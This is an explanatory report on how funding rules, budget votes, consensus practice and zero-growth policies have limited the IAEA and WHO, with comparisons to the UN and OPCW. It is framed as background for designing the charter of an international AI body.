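# How funding formulas and voting rules limit the growth of international organizations, and what an AI body's charter could do differently

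## How international organizations are funded and how their budgets are adopted

States create international organizations by treaty to do work that none of them can do well alone, such as inspecting nuclear plants or tracking epidemics. These organizations cannot tax anyone, so they rely on contributions that member governments owe under the treaty and on voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and others. Founders often start an organization small and expect it to grow with its task. Whether it does depends partly on its funding and voting rules, some of which the founders wrote into the charter and some of which the members added decades later. The founders of an international body for artificial intelligence (AI) would also have to choose such rules before they knew how large its task would become.

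### The IAEA and the WHO

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Article II of its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that its help serves no military purpose. The second duty grew into safeguards, which are inspections and other checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, safeguards became the largest programme in the late 1970s because the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged all its parties without nuclear weapons to accept them. The agency now has 180 member states and a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026. In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the IAEA secretariat put total needs for 2026 at €758.9 million, including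 assistance to developing countries and much work that was not yet funded. Revenue in 2025 was lower, at €708.2 million, of which 34.7% was voluntary, according to the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries.

The World Health Organization (WHO) was established in 1948, when its charter came into force. The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives its objective as "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health" and lists 22 functions, ranging from coordinating international health work to fighting epidemics and setting standards for medicines. The WHO budgets for two years at a time. In May 2025 its members approved $4.2 billion for 2026–2027, or about $2.1 billion a year (WHO, 2025). This base budget excludes items such as emergency appeals, so it is not directly comparable with the $6.8 billion programme budget for 2024–2025 cited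 alongside it in some news reports.

### The kinds of money

An assessed contribution, also called dues, is the formula-based sum a member state is legally bound to pay each year. A voluntary contribution is money a government or other donor chooses to give beyond any assessed contribution. It is earmarked if the donor restricts it to a named purpose.

An organization's regular budget is the one its members adopt and fund mainly through assessed contributions. Extrabudgetary funds are money the organization receives and spends outside the regular budget, most of it voluntary. The IAEA clearly separates the two. Members owe €439.0 million of its €442.1 million regular budget for 2026 as assessed contributions, and nearly all of the remaining €3.1 million is interest.

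One IAEA fund combines features of assessed and voluntary contributions. It pays for technical cooperation, the agency's assistance to members in peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and has existed since the agency was founded. Each year the members agree on a target for the fund (€98 million in the draft for 2027), and the agency calculates each member's share from the scale it uses for dues, but no member has to pay. Mayhew and Kirsten call these payments "assessed voluntary contributions". When the fund runs short, projects that the members have already approved wait on a list until a donor pays for them.

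The WHO instead adopts a single programme budget and pays for it from both assessed and voluntary contributions. According to its website, assessed contributions cover less than 20% of the total. The IAEA's regular budget is a sum that governments owe, while the WHO's budget is a spending plan, and the secretariat still has to raise much of the money after the vote. *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years* (Chakamba, 2025) reports that the director-general had secured a little over $2.6 billion, or 60% of the plan for 2026–2027, when the members approved it.

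Donors also attach different conditions to voluntary money. In 2022–2023, 6.6% of the WHO's voluntary contributions came with no conditions. Another 6% was "thematic", meaning that the donor named a broad area and left the details to the WHO. The other 87% was tightly earmarked for a specific programme, with a deadline for spending it. If more than four-fifths of the WHO's income is voluntary, then roughly 70% of its total income is tightly earmarked.

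### From the secretariat's draft to an adopted budget

IAEA members negotiate the budget for two years at a time, though legally they adopt it one year at a time. The secretariat, the permanent staff under a director general, first consults its own departments. The director general then sends members a draft early in the year before the two-year period starts. Their delegates bargain over it in a working group co-chaired by a developed and a developing country, and then in the Programme and Budget Committee, which meets in early May. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, recommends a budget in June, and the General Conference, where every member has one vote, approves it in September. Either body needs a two-thirds majority if it votes. Mayhew and Kirsten report that delegates usually get stuck on how to balance technical cooperation and other promotion of nuclear technology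 against safeguards, safety and security.

The budget for 2026–2027 went through each of these stages. The secretariat's draft included a price rise of 3.8% for each year, calculated from a forecast of euro-area inflation and a correction factor. This would have kept the budget's purchasing power constant, a policy known as zero real growth. The members instead agreed on zero nominal growth, the same sum as in 2025, and the Board left the price rise out of its recommendation. The decision cut €51.0 million from the draft, about €17 million in the first year and €34 million in the second. The second year's cut is larger because its price rise would have come on top of the first.

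The important bargaining over the IAEA's budget happens in the spring, and little is left to decide when the General Conference meets in September. Under Article XIV.A of the Statute, the Conference can approve the Board's estimates or return them with recommendations, but it cannot set its own figure. In its resolution for 2024, *Regular Budget Appropriations for 2024* (2023), the Conference accepted the Board's recommendations and appropriated €430,020,873 for operations.

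Midway through each two-year period, the members review the budget for the second year. The draft update for 2027, which they discussed in May 2026, was flat again. The Group of 77 complained that funding for 2026–2027 was already below what it considered necessary. The EU (2026) warned that repeated flat budgets "will not be sustainable over time" without harm to the agency's work, but it supported the draft "in the spirit of consensus". The Group of 77 took note of the draft.

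The WHO's procedure has the same three steps. The director-general prepares the budget estimates, the 34-member Executive Board considers them and passes them on with any recommendations, and the World Health Assembly, which includes all member states, reviews and approves them. The WHO Constitution does not require the Assembly to send a budget back to the Board if the Assembly wants a different one.

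### From the scale of assessments to a treasury

Once the budget total is set, the members divide it according to the scale of assessments, a table that fixes each member's percentage share. Both organizations take their scales from the United Nations, where every three years the General Assembly adopts a scale meant to reflect each state's capacity to pay. In the scale for 2025–2027, Algeria's share is 0.087% and Afghanistan's is 0.005%.

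The UN and the IAEA have slightly different members, so the IAEA has to adjust the UN percentages to make them add up to 100. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) shows the calculation for 2026. The share of the largest payer, the United States, rises from 22% at the UN to 25% at the IAEA. The 21 smallest payers stay at 0.001% each. That leaves 74.979% for the other members, whose UN shares add up to 77.944%. The secretariat divides the first figure by the second and multiplies each of these members' UN shares by the result, 0.9619599, to get its base rate.

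Take a member whose UN share is 0.100%. Its IAEA base rate is 0.100 × 0.9619599, or about 0.0962%, and its bill for 2026 looks like this:

| Part of the regular budget | All members owe | This member owes |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | €172,419,869 | €165,861 |
| Everything else | €266,553,332 | €256,414 |
| Total | €438,973,201 | €422,275 |

The secretariat keeps the two parts separate because the poorest members still get a discount on the base rate for safeguards, and 32 mostly rich members make up the difference. The agency also bills in both euros and dollars, since it spends some of its money in dollars. This member would owe about €363,500 and $58,700, which the agency adds together at a fixed rate of one euro to one dollar.

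The WHO adjusts the UN scale in a similar way, and its Assembly approves the result every two years. Its website misleadingly describes dues as a percentage of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Each country's percentage is actually a share of the organization's assessed total, and GDP is the main factor in setting that share. If every member's economy doubled, every share and every bill would stay the same. The total rises only if the members decide to raise it.

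The director general then writes to each government. Payment is due within 30 days of the letter or on the first day of the financial year, whichever is later. How a government pays depends on national law. In the United States, Congress has to appropriate the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021), the dues came to between $101 million and $108 million a year from 2017 to 2021 and go through an account for contributions to international organizations. Most voluntary money comes from a different account, for nonproliferation and related programmes, and it was nearly as large, at $94.8 million in most of those years. The American fiscal year starts in October and the agency's in January. The United States also put off part of its payments in the 1980s and never caught up, so about 70% of each bill gets paid a year late. The agency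 can therefore run short of cash even after its budget is adopted. In June 2026, according to the EU's statement *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), more than half of the members had not paid for the year, and the agency had enough money to run until mid-August.

### The finance clauses in the two charters

Article XIV of the IAEA's Statute divides the agency's costs into two classes. The first, "administrative expenses", includes meetings, most of the staff, the preparation of projects, the distribution of information and safeguards. The Board deducts whatever the agency can recover from states under safeguards agreements and apportions the rest among the members, using a scale that the General Conference sets according to UN principles.

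The second class covers the materials, plant, equipment and services that the agency would acquire or provide to its members. The founders wanted the money for these to come mainly from users. Article XIV.E directs the Board to set charges high enough to meet the costs, less any voluntary contributions it decides to put towards them. The founders had in mind an agency that would store nuclear material and supply it to members, and they devoted all of Article IX to this. The agency has very little income of this sort today. Its 2026 budget includes €3.6 million for reimbursable work such as printing, medical services and laboratory analysis, of which €1.5 million is recovered under safeguards agreements.

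Voluntary contributions and any surplus from charges go into a general fund, which the Board may use as it sees fit if the General Conference approves. The Board may also accept gifts and borrow, under rules that the Conference approves, but it may not make the members liable for a loan. The clearest evidence that the founders wanted a small agency is outside the finance article, in Article VII.C, which sets out the principle that the permanent staff "shall be kept to a minimum".

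Under Article 56 of the WHO's constitution, the Assembly approves the budget and apportions "the expenses" among the members by a scale it chooses, with no separate class of costs for users to cover. Article 57 allows the Assembly or the Board to accept gifts and bequests if the attached conditions are acceptable to them and consistent with the organization's objective and policies, so earmarking was legal from the start. Article 58 sets up a special fund for emergencies, which the Board can spend at its discretion. Article 50(f) lets a regional committee recommend that governments in its region pay extra if the region's share of the central budget is too small.

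Neither charter caps the budget, limits how fast it may grow, or provides for a fallback budget if the members fail to agree on a new one. In both organizations, adding any of these by amendment would take a two-thirds vote of the assembly and then acceptance by two-thirds of the member governments.

### Three meanings of "ceiling"

To judge whether a rule kept an organization near its early size, we need to know which quantity stopped growing and whether the founders made the rule or the members added it later. The limit may apply to total income from all sources. It may apply to the money the organization controls, meaning assessed contributions and gifts without conditions, which its governing bodies can move to whatever they think most urgent. Or it may apply to core functions, the tasks that the charter and related treaties require the organization to perform.

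An organization's total income and the money it controls need not move together. The IAEA's operational regular budget rose from €362.5 million in 2018 to €436.1 million in 2026, an increase of 20% before inflation. Over the same years, the work that the regular budget did not cover and for which the secretariat hoped to find donors grew from under €90 million to €187.6 million. At the WHO, total income and controlled money moved in opposite directions. In May 2025, members raised assessed contributions by 20% and, at the same session, adopted a budget of $4.2 billion instead of the $5.3 billion first planned. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* attributed the cut to the departure of the largest donor.

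A budget total does not show how each core function is funded. The IAEA's regular budget for safeguards and related verification is €171.4 million in 2026, the same as in 2025, although the agency already applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material. Nuclear security, the protection of such material against theft and sabotage, depends far more on donations. When the IAEA created a nuclear security fund in 2002, the options included two kinds of compulsory payment, but the fund was made voluntary, with no target sums. For 2026 the programme has €7.3 million from the regular budget and needs another €43.0 million from donors. If those donors stopped giving, the programme would lose most of its funding without any vote at the IAEA.

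## Budget votes and the power to withhold payment

Under their charters, both the IAEA and the WHO can adopt a larger budget over the objection of their biggest contributors. Delegates rarely try this. A budget vote only settles what governments owe, and the organization cannot force them to pay.

### The two-thirds rule

Under Article XIV.H of the IAEA Statute, a budget needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting" in both the Board and the General Conference. If every member votes, it needs 24 of 35 votes in the Board and 120 of 180 in the Conference. Abstentions do not count as votes, so they can lower the number needed.

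Most other decisions take a simple majority. The Board can therefore give the agency a new task with 18 votes and then fall short of the 24 needed to fund it.

Article 60 of the WHO's constitution lists questions that need a two-thirds vote of the Assembly, such as treaties and constitutional amendments, but the budget is not among them. The members themselves added that requirement through the Assembly's rules of procedure, which require two-thirds for decisions on the amount of the "effective working budget". They could go back to a simple majority without amending the constitution, whereas the IAEA's members would have to amend the Statute.

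The IAEA's two-thirds rule already gives the richer members a formal veto if they act together, because 12 of the Board's 35 votes can block a budget. Article VI reserves four elected seats for western Europe and three for eastern Europe. The members the Board designates for their advanced nuclear technology usually include the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Developing countries come closer to two-thirds in the General Conference, but the Conference cannot set its own budget figure. The two largest payers, the United States and China, have only one Board vote each, so their individual influence over the budget has to come from something other than their votes.

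### What a contested vote does to the money

The United States and China together account for 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, according to Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. Suppose the other members vote for a 10% rise and both of these governments object. If the old budget was 100, the new one is 110. The two objectors owe 49.5 of it and everyone else owes 60.5. The agency's income then depends on what the objectors decide to pay:

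| What the two objectors pay | Cash the agency receives (old budget = 100) |
|---|---|
| The whole new bill | 110.0 |
| Only their old bill | 105.5 |
| Half of the new bill | 85.3 |
| Nothing | 60.5 |

If the objectors pay nothing, the agency receives 39.5% less than before, even though the members voted for a 10% increase. The objectors can cancel the whole increase by withholding only 10 of the 49.5 they owe, or about a fifth.

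The other members cannot realistically make up the shortfall by voting for a larger budget. To keep the agency's cash at 100 without the two objectors, they would need a budget of about 182, since 55% of 182 is 100, and each of them would have to pay 82% more than before. A single member can also cancel a 10% rise by withholding its payment if it owes more than about 9.1% of the total. Only the United States and China owe that much.

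A government that withholds its dues also risks losing services it values, which should discourage it from withholding, but it can pay for those services separately. Carlson and Tilemann describe governments that insisted on small regular budgets and then made voluntary payments for the programmes they considered vital. The same method would let a government withhold its dues and still fund the inspections it cares about most.

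### How the UN came to adopt budgets by consensus

The UN's members ran into this problem in the 1960s. The UN Charter also gives each state one vote in the General Assembly and requires a two-thirds majority on budgetary questions. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay their shares of peacekeeping operations they considered unlawful. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the disputed costs were expenses of the organization, which members must bear. By 1964 Soviet arrears had passed the limit at which a member loses its vote under Article 19 of the Charter. The Assembly avoided a confrontation by conducting almost its entire session that year without formal votes. In August 1965 the United States stopped trying to enforce Article 19 and announced that it reserved the right to make similar exceptions for itself.

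Congress made such an exception twenty years later. The United States then owed 25% of the UN's regular budget, while a two-thirds majority of the Assembly could consist of states that together paid only a few percent. In 1985 Senator Nancy Kassebaum won an amendment to the law that authorizes State Department spending. Starting in fiscal year 1987, the amendment barred the United States from paying more than 20% of the budget of the UN or any of its specialized agencies unless that organization gave members votes on budgetary matters in proportion to their contributions. For the UN's regular budget, this meant withholding a fifth of what the United States owed.

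The UN could not easily have met this condition, because weighted voting would have required a Charter amendment. Amendments need ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, one of which was the Soviet Union.

The General Assembly offered a substitute in December 1986 with resolution 41/213, which kept the voting rule but changed the steps before the vote. In the year before each new budget, the secretary-general had to submit an outline with a preliminary total, the priorities, the rate of real growth and the size of a contingency fund. The Committee for Programme and Coordination, made up of 21 member states, examined the outline. It continued to decide by consensus under the resolution, so one determined member could hold up its agreement on the total before the secretariat had written the budget. New activities during the budget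 period had to fit within the contingency fund, replace something else or wait. The Assembly also asked its finance committee, the Fifth Committee, to seek the "broadest possible agreement".

Congress responded in 1987 by loosening the law. It released 40% of the American contribution at once and made most of the rest depend on the president's finding that the UN was carrying out its reforms, including budgeting by consensus. Consensus let the United States block a budget by objecting, although it never got weighted voting. It could also still threaten to withhold payment if other members went back to outvoting it.

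The two-thirds rule remained in force alongside this procedure. In December 2007 the Assembly adopted a budget by 142 votes to 1, with the United States opposed. Votes on the whole budget are unusual, and members have still reached agreement in much harder times. IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the Assembly adopted the budget without a vote on 30 December, after heated debates over staff cuts, political missions and late contributions.

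### Consensus at the IAEA

The Kassebaum amendment covered the UN and its specialized agencies, which legally do not include the IAEA. The IAEA's members nevertheless negotiate budgets in much the same way, aiming for a text that nobody will oppose. This is why the EU could call the flat draft budget for 2027 unsustainable and still support it.

They treat policy resolutions similarly. In its guide to the 2025 General Conference, the IAEA explains that a committee of all members tries to reach consensus on each text before the plenary, the full meeting of the Conference, takes it up. If the committee can't agree, the draft can still go to the plenary for a decision, so delegates bargain knowing that a vote is always available.

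Large payers can also use money to influence decisions unrelated to the budget. When the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation in September 1982, the United States walked out and suspended its participation and payments until the following year. In September 2025 Iran withdrew a draft resolution against attacks on nuclear facilities, co-sponsored by Russia and China, shortly before a vote. According to Israel National News, anonymous Western diplomats attributed the withdrawal to American lobbying, which reportedly included a threat to cut the agency's funding. Iran's ambassador presented it as a gesture of goodwill. If the diplomats are right, the United States stopped a text that needed only a simple majority.

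### The penalty for not paying

The IAEA Statute has one automatic penalty for non-payment. Under Article XIX.A, a member "shall have no vote in the Agency" if its arrears equal or exceed the contributions due from it for the preceding two years. The General Conference may let such a member vote if the Conference is satisfied that the failure to pay is due to conditions beyond the member's control. The Statute does not provide for interest on late payments.

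This penalty barely applies to the ways large payers withhold money. A government that stops paying entirely keeps its vote for two years. One that pays every bill a year late can keep its vote indefinitely, because its arrears never exceed one year's dues. The United States comes close to this by usually paying most of each bill a year late. A government that protests a 10% rise by paying only the old amount falls behind by one-eleventh of its dues each year, so it would lose its vote only after 22 years.

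Together, the United States and China could owe up to about €395 million at 2026 rates, almost 90% of a year's regular budget, and both still vote.

Carlson and Tilemann argue that the rule has so far been enough to deter prolonged default. That may be true, but an agency that spends its budget within the year is in financial trouble long before any member is two years behind. The UN's experience suggests that a large debtor can also bargain over paying what it still owes. In 1999 the United States came close to losing its vote in the General Assembly and paid enough to keep it. Congress had meanwhile offered to pay off much of the older debt if the UN lowered the American share. In December 2000 the Assembly cut the maximum share from 25% to 22%, a permanent change in the formula that the United States had obtained by withholding money.

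Poor members are more at risk of losing their voting rights over unpaid dues. The IAEA documents for the 2025 conference include a letter from Afghanistan about restoring its voting rights and a report on members paying off their debts in instalments. Afghanistan's dues are roughly €20,000 a year, compared with more than €100 million for the United States.

Under a stronger measure in Article XIX.B, the General Conference may suspend a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute, if the Board recommends it and two-thirds of the Conference agree. Years of deliberate late payment might qualify. But suspension would give a government that is already reluctant to pay a reason to stop completely. A member can also withdraw by written notice under Article XVIII, and it then owes its budget contribution only for the year in which it leaves. The WHO's constitution is more flexible on paper.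 Article 7 allows the Assembly to suspend both the votes and the services of a member that fails to pay, on whatever conditions it thinks proper, but the United States still left the WHO.

### The IAEA's cash crisis of 2026

The IAEA had come close to running out of cash before. In September 2023 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that he could not plan ahead without knowing whether he could pay salaries in a month, World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. In November 2025 he told the Board that late dues had again caused a serious liquidity problem, according to the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). All EU members had paid in full by then.

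The accounts for 2025 showed that members owed €124.2 million to the regular budget, nearly a third of the year's assessment. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called the increase in unpaid contributions "unprecedented". If the United States was still paying 70% of its bill a year late, that usual delay would account for about €75 million. The other €50 million or so is harder to explain by the timing of US payments. The secretariat had used 99.8% of its regular budget for the year, so it had almost no unspent money to cover the shortfall.

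The agency has a Working Capital Fund for such gaps, and its members set the fund's level each year in a separate IAEA budget resolution. They have long kept it at €15.21 million, which is less than two weeks of the 2026 regular budget and about an eighth of the unpaid €124.2 million. The fund can cover a short delay by small and medium-sized payers, but not two months of dues from either the United States or China.

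Grossi warned the Board in June 2026 that the money would run out in mid-August, and the EU noted that some of the largest contributors had not yet paid. Carlson and Tilemann mainly blame the United States and China, which together owe roughly $250 million a year and have increasingly paid late. They report that Grossi also warned in June that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. Those obligations include inspections under safeguards agreements with some 180 countries.

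The agency did not close in August, and it held its General Conference from 14 to 18 September. But the financial crisis was continuing when Carlson and Tilemann wrote on 9 September, and it is unclear how much of the missing money has arrived since. US policy showed little sign of changing in the autumn. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker 2026) described restrictions on American money for two leading nonproliferation agencies that the State Department itself had identified as serving national security.

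In 2026, UN officials also expected their cash to run out in mid-August. The United States and China account for 42% of the UN's regular budget, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026). The UN's top management official told the Fifth Committee that members had to pay in full and on time or overhaul the financial rules, as the United Nations reported in *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*. In August, the American government told Congress that it planned to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owed the UN, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026).

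Smaller bodies had to cut their work. *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the World Trade Organization planned to cut spending by about 10%, partly through hiring freezes, after the United States fell back into arrears and more members paid late. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects for chemical weapons much as the IAEA inspects for nuclear ones, was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in late November. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW might have to pause destroying banned munitions in Syria.

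### The missing resolutions of September 2026

The IAEA's members failed to agree on policy as well as money. The General Conference normally passes five broad resolutions each year to guide the secretariat's work on peaceful uses of nuclear technology, safeguards, safety, security and technical cooperation. In September 2026 it adopted none, according to *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti on a statement by Russia's mission in Vienna. The mission regretted the outcome and gave no reason for it, remarking only that the session had been about 20 hours shorter than the previous year's, which had lasted until the early hours of Saturday.

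The voting rule does not explain the failure, because these resolutions need only a simple majority under Article V. The same session adopted a resolution from Egypt that calls for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, the Egyptian foreign ministry announced (Xinhua, *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East*, 2026). Members have usually put that text to a vote. The other five most likely failed because delegations could not agree on the wording and nobody had both the votes and the will to force a decision.

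The practice had been weakening for some time. In 2024 the committee seemed to broadly agree on all of the nuclear safety resolution except paragraph 117, according to the IAEA's plenary record (2024). In 2025 some of the negotiated resolutions failed. In its *EU Statement* to the UN General Assembly, the European Union regretted this and noted that the 2024 versions therefore remained in effect.

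Members can live with deadlock on policy partly because the secretariat carries on under the old text if they fail to agree. The Statute does not let the agency carry on under an old budget in the same way, so without a new one it would have no clear authority to spend. Members therefore have to agree on a figure, and last year's is the easiest to defend.

### Why amendments stall

The members could change any of these rules by amending the Statute, but no amendment to the finance article has ever taken effect. The Statute has changed three times, in 1963, 1973 and 1989, and each amendment concerned the composition of the Board.

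In 1999, the IAEA's General Conference approved an amendment that would replace the annual budget in Article XIV.A of the agency's statute with a two-year budget. The reform was uncontroversial and would mostly save time, but it still needed acceptance by two-thirds of the member governments. By 2015, 57 of the required 108 had accepted it. The agency has since grown to 180 members, which raises the requirement to 120. Unless at least 12 more governments have accepted since 2015, the amendment is now further from taking effect than it was then.

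An amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 to 43 seats, which the Conference also approved in 1999, has not taken effect either. At the 2025 General Conference, supporters held an event on how to bring it into force, according to the VCDNP (2025), a Vienna research centre on disarmament and non-proliferation.

A government can hold up an amendment by leaving it off its parliament's agenda, since failing to act has the same effect as refusing. Each new member also raises the number of acceptances required. The delay did little harm in the case of the two-year budget, because members began to negotiate two years at a time and kept the annual vote as a formality. Members cannot work around every clause so easily. A stricter penalty for arrears, for example, would have to go through the full procedure, since Article XIX itself specifies when a member loses its vote. No single government could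 veto such an amendment, but Article XVIII expressly allows a member to withdraw if it is unwilling to accept an amendment.

### The case for and against consensus

One argument for adopting budgets by consensus is that an international organization depends on its members' willingness to pay. A budget of 100 that every member funds gives it more money than a budget of 110 that brings in 60.5. Governments that have agreed to a programme are also more likely to admit inspectors, supply experts and defend the spending at home. The UN's experience in the 1980s partly supports the argument, because the US Congress eased its restrictions after the General Assembly adopted resolution 41/213. Consensus also gives developing countries some protection. They pay a small part of the IAEA's budget, but they can refuse to agree to one that neglects technical cooperation.

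The drawback is that any one government can prevent growth by continuing to object, even when all the others want it. For example, the 2026–2027 budget was flat even though the secretariat had asked only for enough to offset inflation.

The events of 2026 further weaken the case for consensus, because they suggest that large payers can get the budget they want and still not pay for it. Nobody had outvoted the United States or China on the IAEA's flat budget. The UN's 2026 budget included deep cuts and passed without a vote, yet six months later the UN was also warning that it would run out of cash. Both organizations might have received even less after a contested vote. But if agreement does not secure payment, the members who gave up growth to reach it got little in return.

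The OPCW provides some evidence of what happens when members vote on a budget. Its treaty requires members to seek consensus, wait 24 hours if they fail, and then decide by a two-thirds majority. In November 2018 they used this procedure to adopt a larger budget by 99 votes to 27. Russia led the opposition to the increase, which helped pay for a team that identifies who is behind chemical attacks. Russia owed only around 3% of the budget, so it could not have done much damage by withholding its dues. The OPCW set up the team, and its crisis in 2026 came mainly from the arrears of the United States, which had supported the larger budget in 2018. Members can therefore use a two-thirds vote to overrule a government that pays a small share, but neither voting nor consensus protects an organization that depends on one or two governments for much of its income.

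## Zero-growth budgets at the IAEA

In most years since 1985, the IAEA's members have held its regular budget to zero real growth, which allows increases only for inflation. They have sometimes chosen zero nominal growth, which allows no increase at all. They could drop either policy at any budget round, but their practice of deciding budgets by consensus has helped governments that oppose growth keep these limits.

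### How zero growth compounds

One year of either policy makes little difference, but the losses compound. If prices rise at a yearly rate *i* and the budget stays at the same sum, its purchasing power after *n* years is 1/(1 + *i*)ⁿ of the original. At 3% inflation, a budget with zero nominal growth for 20 years keeps 1/1.03²⁰, or about 55%, of its original purchasing power.

Zero real growth protects purchasing power but ignores workload. If the work grows at a yearly rate *w*, the resources for each unit of work fall to 1/(1 + *w*)ⁿ. A workload that rises 5% a year leaves 38% after 20 years. To keep up, the organization would have to get 2.65 times as much work out of each euro as it did at the start. With a growing workload and a flat nominal budget, it suffers both losses and the fractions multiply:

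| Years | Zero nominal growth, 3% inflation: purchasing power left | Zero real growth, workload up 5% a year: resources left per unit of work | Zero nominal growth with both: resources left per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 78% | 68% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% | 46% |
| 20 | 55% | 38% | 21% |

Skipping an increase for inflation also lowers the starting point for every later budget. By 2027 the IAEA will have about 7% less than if its budget had risen twice by 3.8% to cover inflation. If members then return to zero real growth, that loss will remain, because only real growth could reverse it.

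### The Geneva Group

The pressure for zero growth came mainly from the Geneva Group, which large Western contributors formed in 1964. Carlson and Tilemann, who have both worked on IAEA matters for decades, write that these governments wanted to restrain costs as the membership of international organizations expanded rapidly. In the 1980s the group began to press for zero real growth throughout the UN system, regardless of each organization's tasks. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, this ended the regular real increases in the IAEA's budget that had begun when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

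*What Price Nuclear Governance?* (Findlay 2016), by a former Australian diplomat, gives the fullest account of the group's role at the IAEA. The group then had 17 members, each of which paid more than 1% of UN-system budgets. Britain and the United States chaired it permanently, and the other members included Russia, Mexico, Turkey, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia and much of western Europe. China, now the IAEA's second-largest contributor, was not a member.

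The Geneva Group has no formal powers and does not speak as a bloc at IAEA meetings, but its members coordinate their statements and sometimes lobby the secretariat or other governments together. The secretariat also meets them while preparing the budget. *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* (Shea 2006) reports that staff drew up the safeguards estimates with guidance from the director general and "a sense conveyed informally from the Geneva Group". Some of the restraint therefore takes effect before other member states see a draft.

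The group's members have not always agreed on how strictly to limit the budget. The United States long suggested that "real growth" should mean only spending beyond what the agency needs to meet its statutory obligations, especially safeguards. That definition would have allowed increases above inflation. Canada and Japan wanted a stricter limit. In 1999 an agreement between Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden set zero nominal growth as American policy for the UN but exempted the IAEA. Some other UN bodies, including the WHO, spent years with frozen dues.

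Governments had motives besides saving money. Shea notes that they generally do not want to make international organizations more powerful, because an organization might one day use its influence against them. That would make some of them reluctant to approve growth even if the agency could show that it needed the money.

### How the secretariat calculates the price adjustment

Zero real growth requires an estimate of inflation before the year begins. Findlay explains that in the mid-2010s the secretariat used a method called "semi-full budgeting". For salaries, it used forecasts from the International Civil Service Commission, the UN body that deals with staff pay. For everything else, it used the price increases from the most recent year with complete figures.

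The Group of 77 noted in 2026 that staff costs make up 74% of the operational regular budget. At that share, if pay were forecast to rise by 3% and other prices by 2%, the price adjustment would be 0.74 × 3 + 0.26 × 2, or about 2.7%. Members normally put any real growth into the first year of a two-year budget and allowed only a price adjustment in the second.

A budget set for zero real growth can shrink in real terms if inflation is higher than forecast. In September 2022, members approved a price adjustment of 1.7% for 2023. Inflation was far higher, and Grossi asked for a total adjustment of 11.6% to keep the budget's purchasing power constant. Mayhew and Kirsten report that a special session of the General Conference approved 6.6%. That left the budget about 4.5% below the level Grossi had calculated for zero real growth.

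Developing countries worry that members will now abandon the adjustment. In May 2026 the Group of 77 insisted that the flat budgets for 2026 and 2027 set no precedent for departing from the agreed method, which the agency laid out in a 2018 document.

### Requests and results

Members have occasionally agreed to real growth. In 2003, with support from the George W. Bush administration, they approved a 10% rise in the regular budget, phased in over 2004–2007 at an average of about 2.4% a year. According to Shea, Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of the Safeguards Department, had needed years to convince the Board to spend more on safeguards.

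Later directors general asked for less and less, and members usually approved less than they asked for:

| Budget | The director general's request | What members approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 22% rise | 2.8% for 2008, all for prices |
| 2010–2011 | 11% rise | 2.7% real growth, plus 2.7% for prices |
| 2011 update | 11% rise | 3%, including 1% for prices |
| 2012–2013 | Just over 5% | 2.1% for 2012, including 1.1% for prices |
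| 2014–2015 | 2.1% real growth for 2014 | 0.3% real growth for 2014, plus 1.4% for prices; zero real growth for 2015 |
| 2016–2017 | 1.7% for 2016 | 1.5% for 2016; zero real growth for 2017 |
| 2023 revision | 11.6% for prices | 6.6% for prices |
| 2024–2025 | Zero real growth | Zero real growth |
| 2026–2027 | Zero real growth, with 3.8% a year for prices | Zero nominal growth |

Mohamed ElBaradei, director general until 2009, made the largest requests. When the Board refused even a 4.6% increase for 2008, he warned that the agency's safeguards function was being "eroded over time". In 2008 an independent Commission of Eminent Persons, which he had convened and former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo chaired, called for €80 million immediately, mainly for laboratories and emergency response, and for real increases of about €50 million a year for several years. It expected the budget might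 have to double by 2020. The operational regular budget for 2020 was €377.4 million, only 10% more than in 2014 before adjusting for inflation.

In the next round, the other large contributors held down the increase without the United States. ElBaradei asked for an 11% increase in 2009, and ten governments sent a letter of protest. The new Obama administration did not sign it and was willing to accept more than 5%, but after long negotiations led by a Romanian ambassador, the members settled on 2.7% real growth. ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, asked for 11% again the following year, when many governments were cutting their own budgets after the financial crisis. Findlay partly blames both men for the quarrels, because they misjudged what governments could afford and the secretariat gave too little evidence for its figures.

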